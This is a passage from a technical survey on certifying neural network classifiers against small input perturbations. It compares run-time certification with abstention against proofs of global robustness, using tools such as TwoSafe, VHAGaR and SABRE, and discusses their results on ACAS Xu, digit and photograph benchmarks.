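In two dimensions with multipliers 0.5 and 2, this region is an ellipse that extends 0.5R in one direction and 2R in the other. Its guaranteed Euclidean radius is 0.5R, because an attacker can choose the narrow direction. Hong and colleagues also report a measure based on the region's volume, which equals R here, but they say it is not a formal guarantee. They report that their method improves certified accuracy at large radii by up to 182.6% over earlier smoothing methods.

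The theorem holds for the classifier with fixed noise, but a deployed system may not be running that classifier. Suppose the system certifies x with noise σ(x), and an attacker later submits a nearby input x′. The system has only x′, so it computes σ(x′) and votes with that noise. The certificate at x covers a vote at x′ under σ(x), which the system never takes. Hong and colleagues' prediction algorithm also generates the noise again for each input. A certificate computed at x′ has the same weakness, because it compares x′ with x under σ(x′), while the system labelled x under σ(x).

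Either of two changes would close the gap. The system could store the noise levels for each certified input and reuse them for any later input inside that input's certified region, but it would need a rule for inputs that fall inside two regions with different labels. Or it could use the same pixel noise levels for all inputs. Hong and colleagues offer two versions of this, one with a fixed pattern that puts less noise at the centre of the image and one that learns the levels from the whole data set. In both versions, the smoothed classifier is the same function at x and x′, so the certificate applies to the answer the system gives.

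## The case for certifying each input at run time

A certifier can run on a fixed set of test images before a system goes into use, or on every input the system receives afterwards. In the second case, the system returns the label F(x) if the certifier proves that no perturbation of size up to ε changes it, and otherwise abstains. *Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) calls this inference-time certification and proves that an attacker who can change inputs by at most ε cannot make such a system return a different label.

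Suppose an attacker changes a clean input x by at most ε to produce x̃, and the system certifies x̃. The certificate guarantees that F gives the same output for every input within ε of x̃, including x, so F(x) = F(x̃). The attacker can still make the system abstain, and if F is wrong on x, the system gives the same wrong output on x̃.

Advocates favour run-time certification because it doesn't require them to prove anything about the whole input domain, or even describe it. *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposed checking inputs as they arrive because proving robustness over the whole domain looked hopeless. The space of possible images is huge, and a sensible global requirement would cover only the images that a person could recognise, which nobody can specify formally. A run-time check deals only with the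 inputs the system receives, including kinds that the designers never thought of.

### How a pointwise check gives a global property

A system that labels an input only when it can certify the label, and otherwise abstains, can have a global guarantee. If its certificates are sound and deterministic at radius ε, two inputs within ε of each other never get different labels, though one or both may get an abstention. Izza and Marques-Silva object that proving robustness at selected points does not make a classifier globally robust. This is true of the underlying classifier F, but the system applies the same test to every input it receives, so its guarantee is not limited to selected points.

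Suppose the system answers two such inputs, x₁ and x₂. The certificate at x₁ covers x₂, so F(x₂) = F(x₁). The system returns only labels from F, so it gives both inputs the same label.

Leino and colleagues prove a stronger version that needs certificates of only half the radius. If x₁ and x₂ are at most ε apart, their midpoint m is at most ε/2 from each, so certificates of radius ε/2 at x₁ and x₂ give F(x₁) = F(m) = F(x₂). By the same argument, inputs certified at the full radius ε with different labels are more than 2ε apart.

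This does not contradict the proof that an ordinary classifier on a connected domain has a uniform margin of zero. That proof uses a sequence of points leading from one class to another, with each step shorter than the supposed margin. Here any such sequence has to cross a band of abstentions that is too wide for a single step.

This guarantee holds even if no one knows where the band lies or how much of the domain it covers. For the same reason, it does not limit how often the system abstains. Leino and colleagues point out that a system that always abstains also satisfies the guarantee.

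### What the proof requires

The certificates must be deterministic because the theorem covers all pairs of inputs at once. With randomized smoothing, each certificate has a small probability of being wrong, typically 0.001. For two inputs fixed in advance, the chance that either certificate is wrong is then at most 0.002. That bound doesn't extend to all pairs at once, because there are infinitely many and an attacker can keep trying new ones.

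The proof also uses the same classifier F at every point. A designer who wants fewer abstentions might pass each refused input to a second certified classifier, and perhaps a third. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows that this breaks the guarantee even if every classifier in the cascade has a sound certifier. Suppose the first classifier can't certify x, the second certifies x as "cat", and the first certifies a nearby input x′ as "dog". Each certificate is correct for its own classifier, but the cascade has certified different labels for two neighbouring inputs.

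They built an attack on this weakness and tried it on published cascades for handwritten digits and small photographs. It found adversarial examples for up to 88% of the inputs that a cascade had labelled correctly and certified. One cascade with a claimed certified accuracy of 97% was right on only 11% of inputs under attack. In almost every experiment, the cascade's accuracy under attack was lower than the certified accuracy of its best single member. They propose replacing the cascade with a weighted vote among the classifiers, which has a sound certifier. Leino and colleagues suggest falling back on a slower certifier for the same classifier, which is also safe because a proof about F is valid whichever program finds it.

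Finally, the ball around the received input must contain the clean input. An ordinary distance guarantees this because it is the same in both directions. Other kinds of change are not symmetric. If an attacker can insert up to three words into a message, the clean message is the received one with up to three words deleted, so the certificate has to cover deletions. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, call the set that the certificate must cover the inverse ball.

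The clean input also falls outside the ball if the attacker can make changes larger than ε. For example, Liu and colleagues tested a system for reading digits that refused every image with a certified radius below 0.01 in the maximum norm. It refused only 3% of correctly classified images but all the adversarial examples from two strong attacks. A simpler attack changed pixels by up to 0.1, ten times the radius that the system checked, and the system accepted 5% of the resulting images.

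On a network for small photographs, the radii of that attack's images were nearly the same as those of valid inputs. The strong attacks search for the smallest change that works, so their images lie just across the decision boundary, where margins are tiny. A larger change can move an image deeper into the wrong class. High detection rates at a small radius therefore can't replace a certificate that covers changes as large as the attack's. The digit system also accepted a quarter of the clean images that its network misclassified, because a wrong label can be as stable under small changes as a right one.

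### Abstention as an extra class

Leino and colleagues build the check into the network as one more output, written ⊥. Let class j have the top score yⱼ, and let Kᵢ be a bound on the Lipschitz constant of class i's score. The extra output is

y⊥ = the largest value of yᵢ + (Kᵢ + Kⱼ)·ε over all classes i other than j.

Within distance ε of the input, the score of the top class j can fall by at most Kⱼ·ε, and the score of any other class i can rise by at most Kᵢ·ε. If yⱼ is larger than y⊥, no other class can score higher than j within that distance, and the network returns j. Otherwise ⊥ has the highest score, and the network abstains.

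Suppose the scores are 3.0, 1.6 and 1.2, with constants 1, 1 and 3. For ε = 0.4, the second class gives 1.6 + 2 × 0.4 = 2.4 and the third gives 1.2 + 4 × 0.4 = 2.8, so y⊥ is 2.8, which is below 3.0, and the network answers. For ε = 0.5, the third class gives 3.2, which is above 3.0, and the network abstains. The third class determines y⊥ in both cases, despite having the lowest score, because its score can change fastest.

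Training needs only an ordinary classification loss, with ⊥ added to the list of classes but never marked as the correct answer. The loss falls as the correct class's score rises relative to y⊥, which happens when the gaps between scores widen or the Lipschitz constants shrink. For a network that classifies small photographs (CIFAR-10), the bound on the Lipschitz constant was 15.8 after this training and about 12 million after standard training.

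That network labelled 77.0% of test images correctly, and 58.4% were both labelled correctly and certified at radius 36/255. The better of the two earlier deterministic methods in the paper's main comparison certified 51.3%, though a third, which the researchers learned of only after finishing the work, had reached 58.7%. On 18.6% of images, the network had the right label but the system abstained. For Hu and colleagues' 2026 network, that figure is 11.0%. Some of the progress comes from training on synthetic images, which can add up to 8% to certified accuracy, according to Brau and colleagues.

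The check takes almost no time once the constants have been computed. Leino and colleagues' network certified all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images in 0.4 seconds, while randomized smoothing took over ten hours. Complete verifiers are even slower relative to network size. Liu and colleagues needed 11 seconds for each yes-or-no question about a network with only about 100 neurons. For this reason, Mangal and colleagues (2023) argue that certification is mainly useful for networks trained with it in mind. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025) found soundness faults in the code for Leino and colleagues' certifier and wrote a version with a machine-checked proof, described in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*.

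### Whether one constant for the whole domain is enough

This speed depends on using a single Lipschitz constant everywhere. To certify x, it is enough to know how steep the scores are within ε of x. This local constant is never larger than the global one and is often much smaller. In principle, though, relying on a global constant does not limit which finite sets of inputs can be certified. Leino and colleagues prove that if local constants certify every input in a finite set S at radius ε, there is another classifier that gives the same labels on S and whose global constant certifies all of S at radius ε.

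For two classes, they construct it as follows:

1. By the midpoint argument, any two inputs in S with different labels are more than 2ε apart.
2. Give every possible input the label of the nearest member of S. The boundary of this new classifier consists of points that are equally far from two differently labelled members of S, with no other member closer. Those two members are more than 2ε apart, so the boundary point is more than ε from both of them, and from the rest of S as well.
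3. Let the score g(x) be the signed distance from x to this boundary. Moving x by some distance changes g by at most that distance, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. At every input in S the score is larger than ε in absolute value, so the constant 1 certifies it.

The theorem proves that such a function exists, but not that training will find it or that it will label new inputs well, since g only stores S and looks up the nearest member. The designers also need a good estimate of the constant. In the CIFAR-10 network, a search found slopes of up to 11.0, while the computed bound was 15.8. If 11.0 were the true constant, certified accuracy would rise from 58% to 64%.

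*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) identifies another obstacle. The points at distance ε from a sharp corner in the decision boundary form a curved surface. In a piecewise linear network, such as a ReLU network, the points that a Lipschitz bound only just certifies form a surface made of flat pieces, so the two surfaces can't match exactly.

When d flat pieces of the boundary meet at right angles and the network's score follows them, the Lipschitz check rejects every point in the cube of side ε just outside the corner. Only the points within ε of the corner have a margin of ε or less, so the check rejects 21% of the cube needlessly in two dimensions and more than 99% in ten. A larger network can use more flat pieces to approximate the curved edge of the region within ε of the corner, and Leino suggests smooth activation functions as a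 way to avoid the extra size.

### Why margins should follow the data

Another argument for pointwise margins is that some classes lie close together and others far apart, so a radius that suits one part of the domain may be wrong for another. For example, four equally likely inputs on a line might be labeled "no" at 0, "yes" at 0.2, "yes" at 4 and "no" at 8. The label changes across a gap of 0.2 on the left and a gap of 4 on the right.

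If a classifier must be correct and robust at all four inputs with a single radius, that radius must be below 0.1, because otherwise the balls around 0 and 0.2 would overlap. A radius that small hardly constrains the classifier in the wide gap. For example, a classifier that switches to "no" at 4.1 meets the requirement, even though its margin at the input 4 is only 0.1 and the nearest real "no" is 4 away.

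If the radius is 1, no classifier can be correct and robust at both 0 and 0.2. A classifier can therefore be correct and robust on at most three of the four inputs, and one that returns "yes" for everything below 6 achieves this. It is wrong at 0 but has a margin of 6 there, so a run-time certifier would certify the wrong answer.

Placing the boundaries halfway across each gap, at 0.1 and 6, labels all four inputs correctly, with margins of 0.1 at the two inputs on the left and 2 at the two on the right. *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness* (Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri, 2021) turns this idea into a general definition. Its ideal classifier gives the most likely label to any input that can occur in the data, and gives any other input the label of the nearest one that can occur. Each input x then has its own robustness region, the set of points closer to x than to any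 data with the opposite label.

They prove that this classifier is as accurate as any classifier can be, even if an answer counts only when it stays correct throughout the input's region. They also prove that no classifier can keep that accuracy while having strictly larger regions at every input. Nearest-neighbour voting approaches this ideal as the number n of training examples grows, as long as the number of voters grows faster than log n. With fewer voters it can fail, because the vote must be correct across a whole region instead of at one point. These results apply to simple methods with unlimited data, so they provide a target but don't show that a trained neural network reaches it.

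Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, reach a similar position and offer a rule for finite data sets. Each training example gets a radius of at most half the distance to the nearest example with a different label, so balls with different labels never overlap. They also show that for some data with a clear gap between the classes, when a fixed radius is slightly too large, the most accurate classifier and the best classifier at that radius disagree on half of all inputs.

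How much this matters in practice depends on the data. Mangal and colleagues (2023) cite evidence that differently labelled images in standard benchmarks are more than 2ε apart at the usual values of ε, and Leino adds that the true separation is far larger. On these data sets, a single small radius does not force any errors, but it does not require the larger margins that many images could have.

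The argument is also stronger against a fixed radius in training than against one in the run-time check. Suppose we run the check at radius 1 on the classifier with boundaries at 0.1 and 6. It abstains at 0 and 0.2, where the classes are close together, instead of making errors, and it answers correctly at 4 and 8. If an input can shift by 1, those abstentions are right, because a received value of 0.1 could have come from either class. The radius for the check should therefore depend on how far attackers or sensor noise can shift an input, and the target margins in training should depend on the distance between classes.

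A system can also report each answer's certified radius, so that different users can apply different thresholds. The midpoint proof extends to this case. If two answers have different labels and certified radii r₁ and r₂, the inputs must be at least r₁ + r₂ apart, because otherwise some point between them would lie inside both balls and would have to be assigned both labels.

### What certificates on test data leave out

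Most published certificates are for test images, and the deployed model then answers every input without a robustness check. None of the guarantees above apply to such a system. Liu and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that certificates for a fixed set of inputs give no information about robustness at inputs outside that set.

A test set supports a statistical claim about accuracy under attack. Mangal and colleagues (2023) prove that if differently labelled inputs are at least 2ε apart and the true label never changes within ε of a real input, expected certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack of size up to ε. With 10,000 randomly drawn test images, measured certified accuracy is within 1.4 percentage points of the expected value with 95% confidence. A measured value of 58.4% therefore means that the classifier should get at least 57% of future images right under attack.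 But without a check at run time, nobody can tell which answers are in that 57%, and the model returns the rest without warning.

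## The case for certifying the whole input domain in advance

Developers can also try to prove, before release, that a model is robust at every input in a stated domain. Katz and colleagues argued for such proofs in 2017 because a model that is robust at the checked points may not be robust at the infinitely many others. Random sampling only partly solves this problem. In *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) add that images have too many dimensions for a finite set of balls to cover, and that each local proof takes too long to repeat at very large scale. Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) call global guarantees a prerequisite for relying on networks in security-critical systems in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*.

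A system that certifies each input at run time and otherwise abstains also has a global guarantee, but it needs a certifier fast enough to run on every input. Its developers also can't tell beforehand which kinds of input it will refuse. Proving the guarantee in advance moves the slow computation into development, and if the proof fails, developers can use the counterexample to see where to retrain.

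An ordinary classifier has a uniform margin of zero on a connected domain because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to a decision boundary. A guarantee for the whole domain therefore either limits how much the scores can change between nearby inputs, as Katz and colleagues propose, or exempts inputs that the network classifies with low confidence.

### Why two runs are harder to check than one

A local check fixes one input, while in a global check both inputs can be anywhere in the domain. Katz and colleagues' global property has an input distance ε and a tolerance η: for any two inputs in the domain at most ε apart, the network's score for each class must differ by less than η. The verifier handles this with a two-copy encoding:

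1. It writes out the network's equations twice, with separate variables for the two inputs x and x′.
2. It requires x and x′ to lie in the domain and to be at most ε apart.
3. It asks a solver for values at which some score differs by η or more between the copies.

If the solver proves that no such values exist, the property holds. Otherwise, the solution is a pair of inputs that violates it.

The second copy of the network doubles the number of ReLUs, which squares the maximum number of sign combinations. With 30 unstable ReLUs in each copy, that maximum rises from about a billion to about a billion billion.

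A large domain also makes more ReLUs unstable. Take a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂). If each coordinate stays within 0.1 of the input (1, 0.5), the sum stays between 1.3 and 1.7, so the neuron returns the sum and the verifier has nothing to split. If both coordinates range from −1 to 1, the sum can have either sign, so the ReLU is unstable. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, counted unstable ReLUs in encodings with 2,068 ReLUs in total. On average, 17 were unstable when an eighth of the input numbers could vary, and 406 were unstable when all of them could.

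Reluplex, the verifier Katz and colleagues published in 2017, could prove local robustness for networks with several hundred nodes but global robustness only for networks with a few dozen. As a compromise for the time being, they recommended bounding how much the scores change around chosen points. Unlike a check on the label, this works even at points near a class boundary. They left open how to choose the points.

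Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen object that a bound on the scores does not settle whether the label changes, but it does for inputs whose top score leads by enough. If every score changes by less than η, the gap between two scores changes by less than 2η, so a lead of at least 2η guarantees that the label stays the same. With η = 0.03, a lead of 0.06 is enough. But the bound has to hold even where the scores change fastest, so the required lead can be much larger than most inputs need.

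### Exempting inputs with low confidence

A classifier's confidence in its answer usually comes from the softmax function, which turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. If the top score is s₁ and the others are s₂ to sₖ, the confidence is

e^(s₁) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(sₖ)).

Inputs on the decision boundary have two equal top scores, so their confidence is at most one half. A property that applies only above some threshold τ can therefore hold for a classifier that has a boundary. Confidence-based global robustness comes in two forms. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues introduced the asymmetric one, and the 2026 paper added the symmetric one:

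- **Asymmetric:** if x has confidence above τ, every input within ε of x gets the same label as x.
- **Symmetric:** if x and x′ are at most ε apart and both have confidence above τ, they get the same label.

Suppose a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels turns the label into "cat" with 60% confidence. With τ = 0.8, this pair violates the asymmetric form but not the symmetric one. A system that rejects every answer below 80% confidence would not return the "cat" label.

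The symmetric form can hold at values of ε where the asymmetric form fails. Let a classifier have one input x and two classes with scores x and 0, so the label changes at x = 0. The confidence reaches 0.75 when |x| is ln 3, or about 1.1. Two inputs with different labels and at least that confidence are at least 2·ln 3, or about 2.2, apart, so the symmetric form holds for any ε below 2.2. The asymmetric form fails once ε exceeds 1.1, because a confident input just above 1.1 is then within ε of the boundary. With ε = 1.5, for example, the inputs 1.1 and −0.4 have different labels, which violates the asymmetric form but not the symmetric one, because the confidence at −0.4 is only about 60%.

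An asymmetric proof guarantees that every input with confidence above τ has a pointwise margin of at least ε. A symmetric proof does not guarantee this, since in the example it allows ε = 1.5 even though the margin at 1.1 is only 1.1. But if the system rejects low-confidence answers, a symmetric proof guarantees that two accepted inputs within ε of each other never get different labels, which is the same guarantee a run-time certifier gives. At run time, the system only has to compare the confidence with a threshold. If people also act on low-confidence labels, they need an asymmetric proof.

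The effect of τ depends on the scale of the scores. If we multiply both scores in the example by 10, no label changes, but the network now reaches 75% confidence at |x| = 0.11, and the safe distance in the symmetric form falls from 2.2 to 0.22. Restoring the distance to 2.2 would require raising τ to about 0.99998. A network that is very confident almost everywhere may therefore need a τ very close to 1.

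### Tracking the difference between two runs

The 2024 verifier passed the two-copy encoding to a complete solver and was tested on networks with at most 15 ReLUs. The 2026 tool, TwoSafe, handles networks with up to 500 ReLUs because it directly bounds the difference between the two runs as well as bounding each run.

Suppose a network outputs h₁ + h₂, where h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between 0 and 1. Bounding each neuron separately puts the output between 0 and 3, which allows the outputs of two runs to differ by 3. If the two runs' inputs differ by at most 0.1 in each coordinate, then each ReLU's input differs by at most 0.2. A ReLU never enlarges a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4, compared with a true maximum of 0.2.

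TwoSafe represents sets of inputs as zonotopes. A zonotope is a centre plus several fixed vectors, called generators, each multiplied by a free number between −1 and 1. For a single input between 0 and 1, the zonotope is 0.5 + 0.5a, where a is the free number. Two runs need two such expressions, and the obvious ways of writing them fail. The table shows the options for ε = 0.1:

| Encoding | x | x′ | What it describes |
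|---|---|---|---|
| One shared number | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a | x and x′ are always equal, so a proof would miss every pair that matters |
| Separate numbers | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5b | x and x′ can differ by 1, ten times the allowed distance |
| Shared number plus a change | 0.5 + 0.5a | 0.5 + 0.5a + 0.1b | x′ runs from −0.1 to 1.1, which is outside the domain |
| Halo | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05b | 0.5 + 0.45a + 0.05c | Both run from 0 to 1 and differ by at most 0.1 |

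In the halo encoding, a sets a common point for the two runs, and b and c each move one input up to 0.05 away from it. This encoding includes every allowed pair of inputs. For most pairs, the common point can be the midpoint. If the midpoint is below 0.05 or above 0.95, the nearer of those two values works instead. For example, the midpoint of 0 and 0.06 is 0.03, so the common point is 0.05, which is within 0.05 of both inputs. Athavale and colleagues checked the general version of this result with the proof assistant Isabelle.

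TwoSafe pushes three zonotopes through the network together, one for each of the two runs and one for the difference between them. It handles the weighted sums in each layer exactly. At an unstable ReLU, it uses a linear approximation and adds a new variable to cover the error. At the output, it solves a linear program for each ordered pair of different classes to check whether one run could confidently give the first class while the other confidently gives the second. A network with five classes needs up to 20 such programs.

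The linear programs can't contain the softmax, so instead of requiring confidence above τ, they require the top score to lead every other score by at least ln(τ/(1 − τ)). Every input with confidence above τ meets this condition, and for two classes the conditions are equivalent. With five classes, if the top score leads four equal scores by 2, the confidence is only 65%, but the lead still meets the condition for τ = 80%. The proof then covers more inputs than it has to, so it stays sound but may be harder to complete. When a program finds a possible violation, TwoSafe runs the network on that pair of inputs and reports a counterexample only if the violation is real.

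If the check is inconclusive, TwoSafe divides the problem by halving the range of a free number. Halving the range of *a*, for example, gives pieces that run from 0 to 0.55 and from 0.45 to 1, and every allowed pair lies wholly inside at least one of them. Cutting the domain at 0.5 and checking each half separately would miss the pair 0.48 and 0.52. For the same reason, neighbouring parts must overlap by ε if the domain is divided among many computers, as Katz and colleagues had suggested.

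### What TwoSafe could prove

Athavale and colleagues tested four networks with a limit of two hours per proof. Law predicts from four inputs whether a law student will pass the bar exam, and has only seven ReLUs. LHC classifies particles at CERN and has 16 inputs and 80 ReLUs. ACAS Xu, the aircraft collision-avoidance system, has five inputs and 300 ReLUs. HAR recognises activities such as walking from 561 sensor measurements and has 500 ReLUs. The tests used thresholds between 0.6 and 0.99:

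| Network | ε | Asymmetric form proved at τ | Asymmetric form unsettled at τ | Symmetric form proved at τ | Symmetric form not proved at τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.001 and 0.1 | 0.6 | – | 0.6 | – |
| LHC | 0.001 | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7 (time ran out) |
| ACAS Xu | 0.001 | 0.7, 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.99 | – |
| HAR | 0.001 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | – | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.99 | – |
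| HAR | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.9, 0.99 | 0.6 (counterexample), 0.7, 0.8 (time ran out) |

TwoSafe proved 12 of the 20 asymmetric properties and 15 of the 20 symmetric ones. The 2024 verifier settled only the Law cases correctly. On the larger networks it ran out of time or memory, or reported counterexamples that Athavale and colleagues inspected and found to be false. Its approximation of the softmax gets worse as the number of classes grows, with an error of up to 0.40 for five classes.

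Size was not the main obstacle for TwoSafe. It completed every HAR proof in under 13 seconds without dividing the problem, while the ACAS Xu proofs took from about two and a half minutes to almost two hours. The HAR network's developers had trained it with a penalty on large weights, which other work has found makes proofs easier.

A higher threshold generally makes the proof easier because it exempts more of the domain, but it also makes the system reject more answers. At ε = 0.01, one two-hundredth of each sensor's range, the HAR network has a symmetric guarantee at τ = 0.9 and a real counterexample at τ = 0.6. A developer who wants the guarantee has to reject activity labels with less than 90% confidence, so the guarantee's practical value depends on how many real readings the network classifies with at least that confidence.

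### Finding the smallest safe lead

TwoSafe needs both ε and τ in advance. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier, VHAGaR, takes only the perturbation and searches for the smallest δ such that no input with confidence δ or more can lose its label under that perturbation. They call this δ the minimal globally robust bound. VHAGaR measures confidence as the gap between the top two scores, without a softmax. It uses the asymmetric form, since the perturbed input may have any confidence.

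In the example with scores x and 0, the lead is |x|. A perturbation of up to 1.5 can change the label of every input with a lead of 1.5 or less, but no others, so the bound lies just above 1.5. For a real network, VHAGaR instead searches for the largest lead that an allowed perturbation can still overcome, because optimisation software can't easily check a condition for every input but can search for one pair of inputs that maximises a quantity.

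The search tightens a lower and an upper bound at the same time. Each pair of inputs it finds raises the lower bound, because the unperturbed input's lead was not enough to protect it. Each proof that no pair exists above some lead reduces the upper bound. The user can stop at any time and rely on the upper bound.

The problem has a yes-or-no variable for every ReLU in both copies, and VHAGaR saves time by linking variables across the copies. If the perturbation blackens a small square of the image, all other pixels are equal in the two copies, so a neuron that depends only on those pixels has the same value in both and needs one variable instead of two. VHAGaR also starts with an attack that changes many images and their perturbations together to search for large leads that a perturbation can overcome. With both techniques, it ran 78.6 times faster than with the plain two-copy encoding.

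Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen tested networks with 20 to 2,077 neurons, allowing three hours for each pair of classes. The networks in the table read handwritten digits. All leads are percentages of the largest lead that any input can reach, averaged over classes or pairs of classes, and pixel values run from 0 to 1:

| Network | Perturbation | Bound on the safe lead | Largest lead in the data set | Estimate from 70,000 images |
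|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | Up to 0.05 per pixel | 57–58% | 73% | 26% |
| 100 neurons, adversarially trained | Up to 0.1 per pixel | 80–81% | 73% | 42% |
| 550 neurons | Up to 0.05 per pixel | 23–44% | 30% | 12% |
| 550 neurons | Black 5 × 5 square in a corner | 9% | 30% | 0% |
| 550 neurons | Rotation by 1° | 71–74% | 30% | 8% |
| 2,077 neurons | Up to 0.05 per pixel | 25% | 42% | 12% |

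The last column supports the argument against checking only known inputs. For the adversarially trained network, a change of 0.1 can alter the labels of some inputs with leads of about 80%, even though someone who examined all 70,000 images would conclude that a lead above 42% is safe.

The same row also shows that a global guarantee can be true but useless. No image in the data set has a lead above 73%, so a guarantee that starts at 81% covers none of them. The 2,077-neuron network does better, since its bound of 25% is well below the 42% lead it reaches on the images it classifies most confidently. A one-degree rotation is barely visible, yet its bound is more than twice the largest lead in the data.

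A likely reason is that VHAGaR considers every possible arrangement of pixels, most of which look like noise. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen say their property could in theory cover only meaningful images, if someone could describe those formally. An input with an 80% lead that a small change can overcome may look nothing like a digit. If so, the system will never receive it, and an attacker has no reason to start from it.

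### Splitting on differences

Fukuda and colleagues returned to Katz and colleagues' property, a limit on how much a score can change, and asked how a verifier should divide a problem it can't settle at once. Their tool, SABRE, starts from RaVeN, an earlier method that bounds the difference between two runs of the network at every neuron. An older approach, interleaved twin encoding, also linked each neuron to its counterpart in the other copy of the network.

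Suppose a ReLU's inputs in the two runs differ by d, where d is between −0.2 and 0.2. RaVeN's basic linear bounds allow the outputs to differ by up to 0.1 even when d is zero, although equal inputs must give equal outputs. SABRE treats positive and negative d as separate cases. If d is positive, the outputs differ by between 0 and d, so the error at d = 0 disappears.

The usual splits, on the sign of a ReLU's input, make the ReLU linear in only one of the two runs and may do little to limit how far apart the runs can be. In a small example, splitting on one neuron's input gave a first bound on the output difference of −0.15 to 0.15, while splitting on the difference between the two runs at that neuron gave −0.067 to 0.15.

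Splitting on differences leaves SABRE's bounds approximate even after every possible split. When d is positive, the outputs may still differ by d (if both inputs are positive), by zero (if both are negative) or by something in between. SABRE is therefore incomplete and cannot prove some true properties, however long it runs.

It was tested against RaVeN and two methods that split on single neurons. Each of these continues from the problems that RaVeN can't solve:

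| Benchmark | Neurons | Problems | Solved by RaVeN | Added by SABRE | Added by the better single-neuron method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 305 | 230 | 42 | 67 | 12 |
| Digits, fully connected | 1,034 | 156 | 31 | 54 | 27 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,518 | 156 | 23 | 27 | 8 |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR) | 4,862 | 158 | 10 | 23 | 31 |
| Traffic signs | 6,287 | 117 | 9 | 33 | 24 |

RaVeN solved 115 of the 817 problems and SABRE another 204, which leaves about three fifths unsolved. On the colour photographs, splitting on single neurons did better than SABRE when the two inputs could differ by only one brightness level, solving 16 problems to SABRE's 5, but SABRE led by 8 to 4 at three levels. Fukuda and colleagues attribute SABRE's shortfall to the network's many unstable ReLUs and to the small differences between the runs, which leave each split with little to improve.

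The networks are much larger than TwoSafe's, but the image domains are far smaller. Each domain is a box around a single image, in which every pixel can move by 2 to 12 brightness levels out of 256. The guarantee covers all pairs of nearby inputs within that box, which is more than a local check covers, but it leaves out nearly all other images. Only the ACAS Xu problems use input ranges that describe how the system would operate.

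### Covering a domain with local proofs

Local certificates can add up to a guarantee for a whole domain if their balls overlap enough to leave no gaps. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* observes that designers are typically not interested in a single ball, and its method for checking groups of balls together would save time in verifying such a cover.

Suppose every point of the domain is within h of some centre, and a verifier certifies that the classifier's label is constant within r + h of every centre. Let x be any input, c a centre within h of x, and x′ any point within r of x. Then x and x′ are both within r + h of c, so the classifier gives them the same label. The classifier is therefore robust at radius r for every input in the domain.

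For a classifier with more than one label on a connected domain, that conclusion is impossible, so at least one certificate must fail however small r and h are. The certificates that succeed still give a guarantee for the points around their centres, and the system can abstain elsewhere. If the property concerns scores instead of labels, every certificate can succeed. When each score stays within η of its value at c throughout the larger ball, it differs by at most 2η between x and x′. Katz and colleagues left open which points to check. Covering the domain is one answer, but it works only when the input has few dimensions.

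ACAS Xu is a natural candidate. It advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid another, based on five numbers, including the two aircraft's speeds and the distance between them. The prototype Katz and colleagues studied has 45 networks with 300 ReLUs each. The objection to VHAGaR's images also doesn't apply to ACAS Xu's inputs, because most combinations of distances, angles and speeds within sensible limits describe a possible encounter.

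Suppose we scale each of the five inputs to run from 0 to 1 and cut each axis into 50 cells. Every point is then within h = 0.01 of the centre of its cell in the maximum norm, so certifying radius 0.02 at every centre guarantees robustness within r = 0.01 of every point. This requires 50⁵, or 312.5 million, certificates. At one second each, a single computer would need about ten years for one network. Katz and colleagues' checks on ACAS Xu used a similar radius, 0.018, and the fastest successful one took 400 seconds without parallel computing. At that speed, certifying every centre would take about 4,000 years.

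Halving both r and h multiplies the number of cells by 32. For a digit image with 784 pixels, even two cells per axis would give about 10²³⁶ cells.

Using equal cells wastes most of this effort, because large boxes are enough wherever the network's output is steady. Adaptive splitting begins with the whole domain and divides only the parts that the verifier can't settle. If the decision boundary were a flat surface at right angles to one axis, it would pass through 50⁴ (6.25 million) of the small cells, or 2% of the total, and only the region near it would need cells that small.

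TwoSafe's proofs for ACAS Xu show how much this can save. Filling their domain with cells 0.002 wide, which makes h equal to ε = 0.001, would take 6.25 billion cells. TwoSafe proved the symmetric property with 168,798 splits at τ = 0.6 and 2,838 at τ = 0.99.

However, that domain is only a small part of the system's range. It is one unit wide in two of the five scaled inputs, 0.08 wide in another and 0.05 wide in the remaining two. The proofs may also be vacuous, because both forms of confidence-based robustness hold automatically if no input in the domain has confidence above τ. TwoSafe found inputs above τ for the other three networks, but none for ACAS Xu. It checks only the centres of the zonotopes it computes, so such inputs may still exist. Finding one would show that the property applies to at least one input, but a developer would still need to know how much of the domain it applies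 to.

SABRE's property has no confidence threshold, so its proofs can't be vacuous in this way. It also allows much larger differences between the two inputs, up to 0.1. With seven minutes per problem, RaVeN and SABRE together solved 109 of the 230 ACAS Xu problems.

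## The case for bounding the failure rate over future inputs

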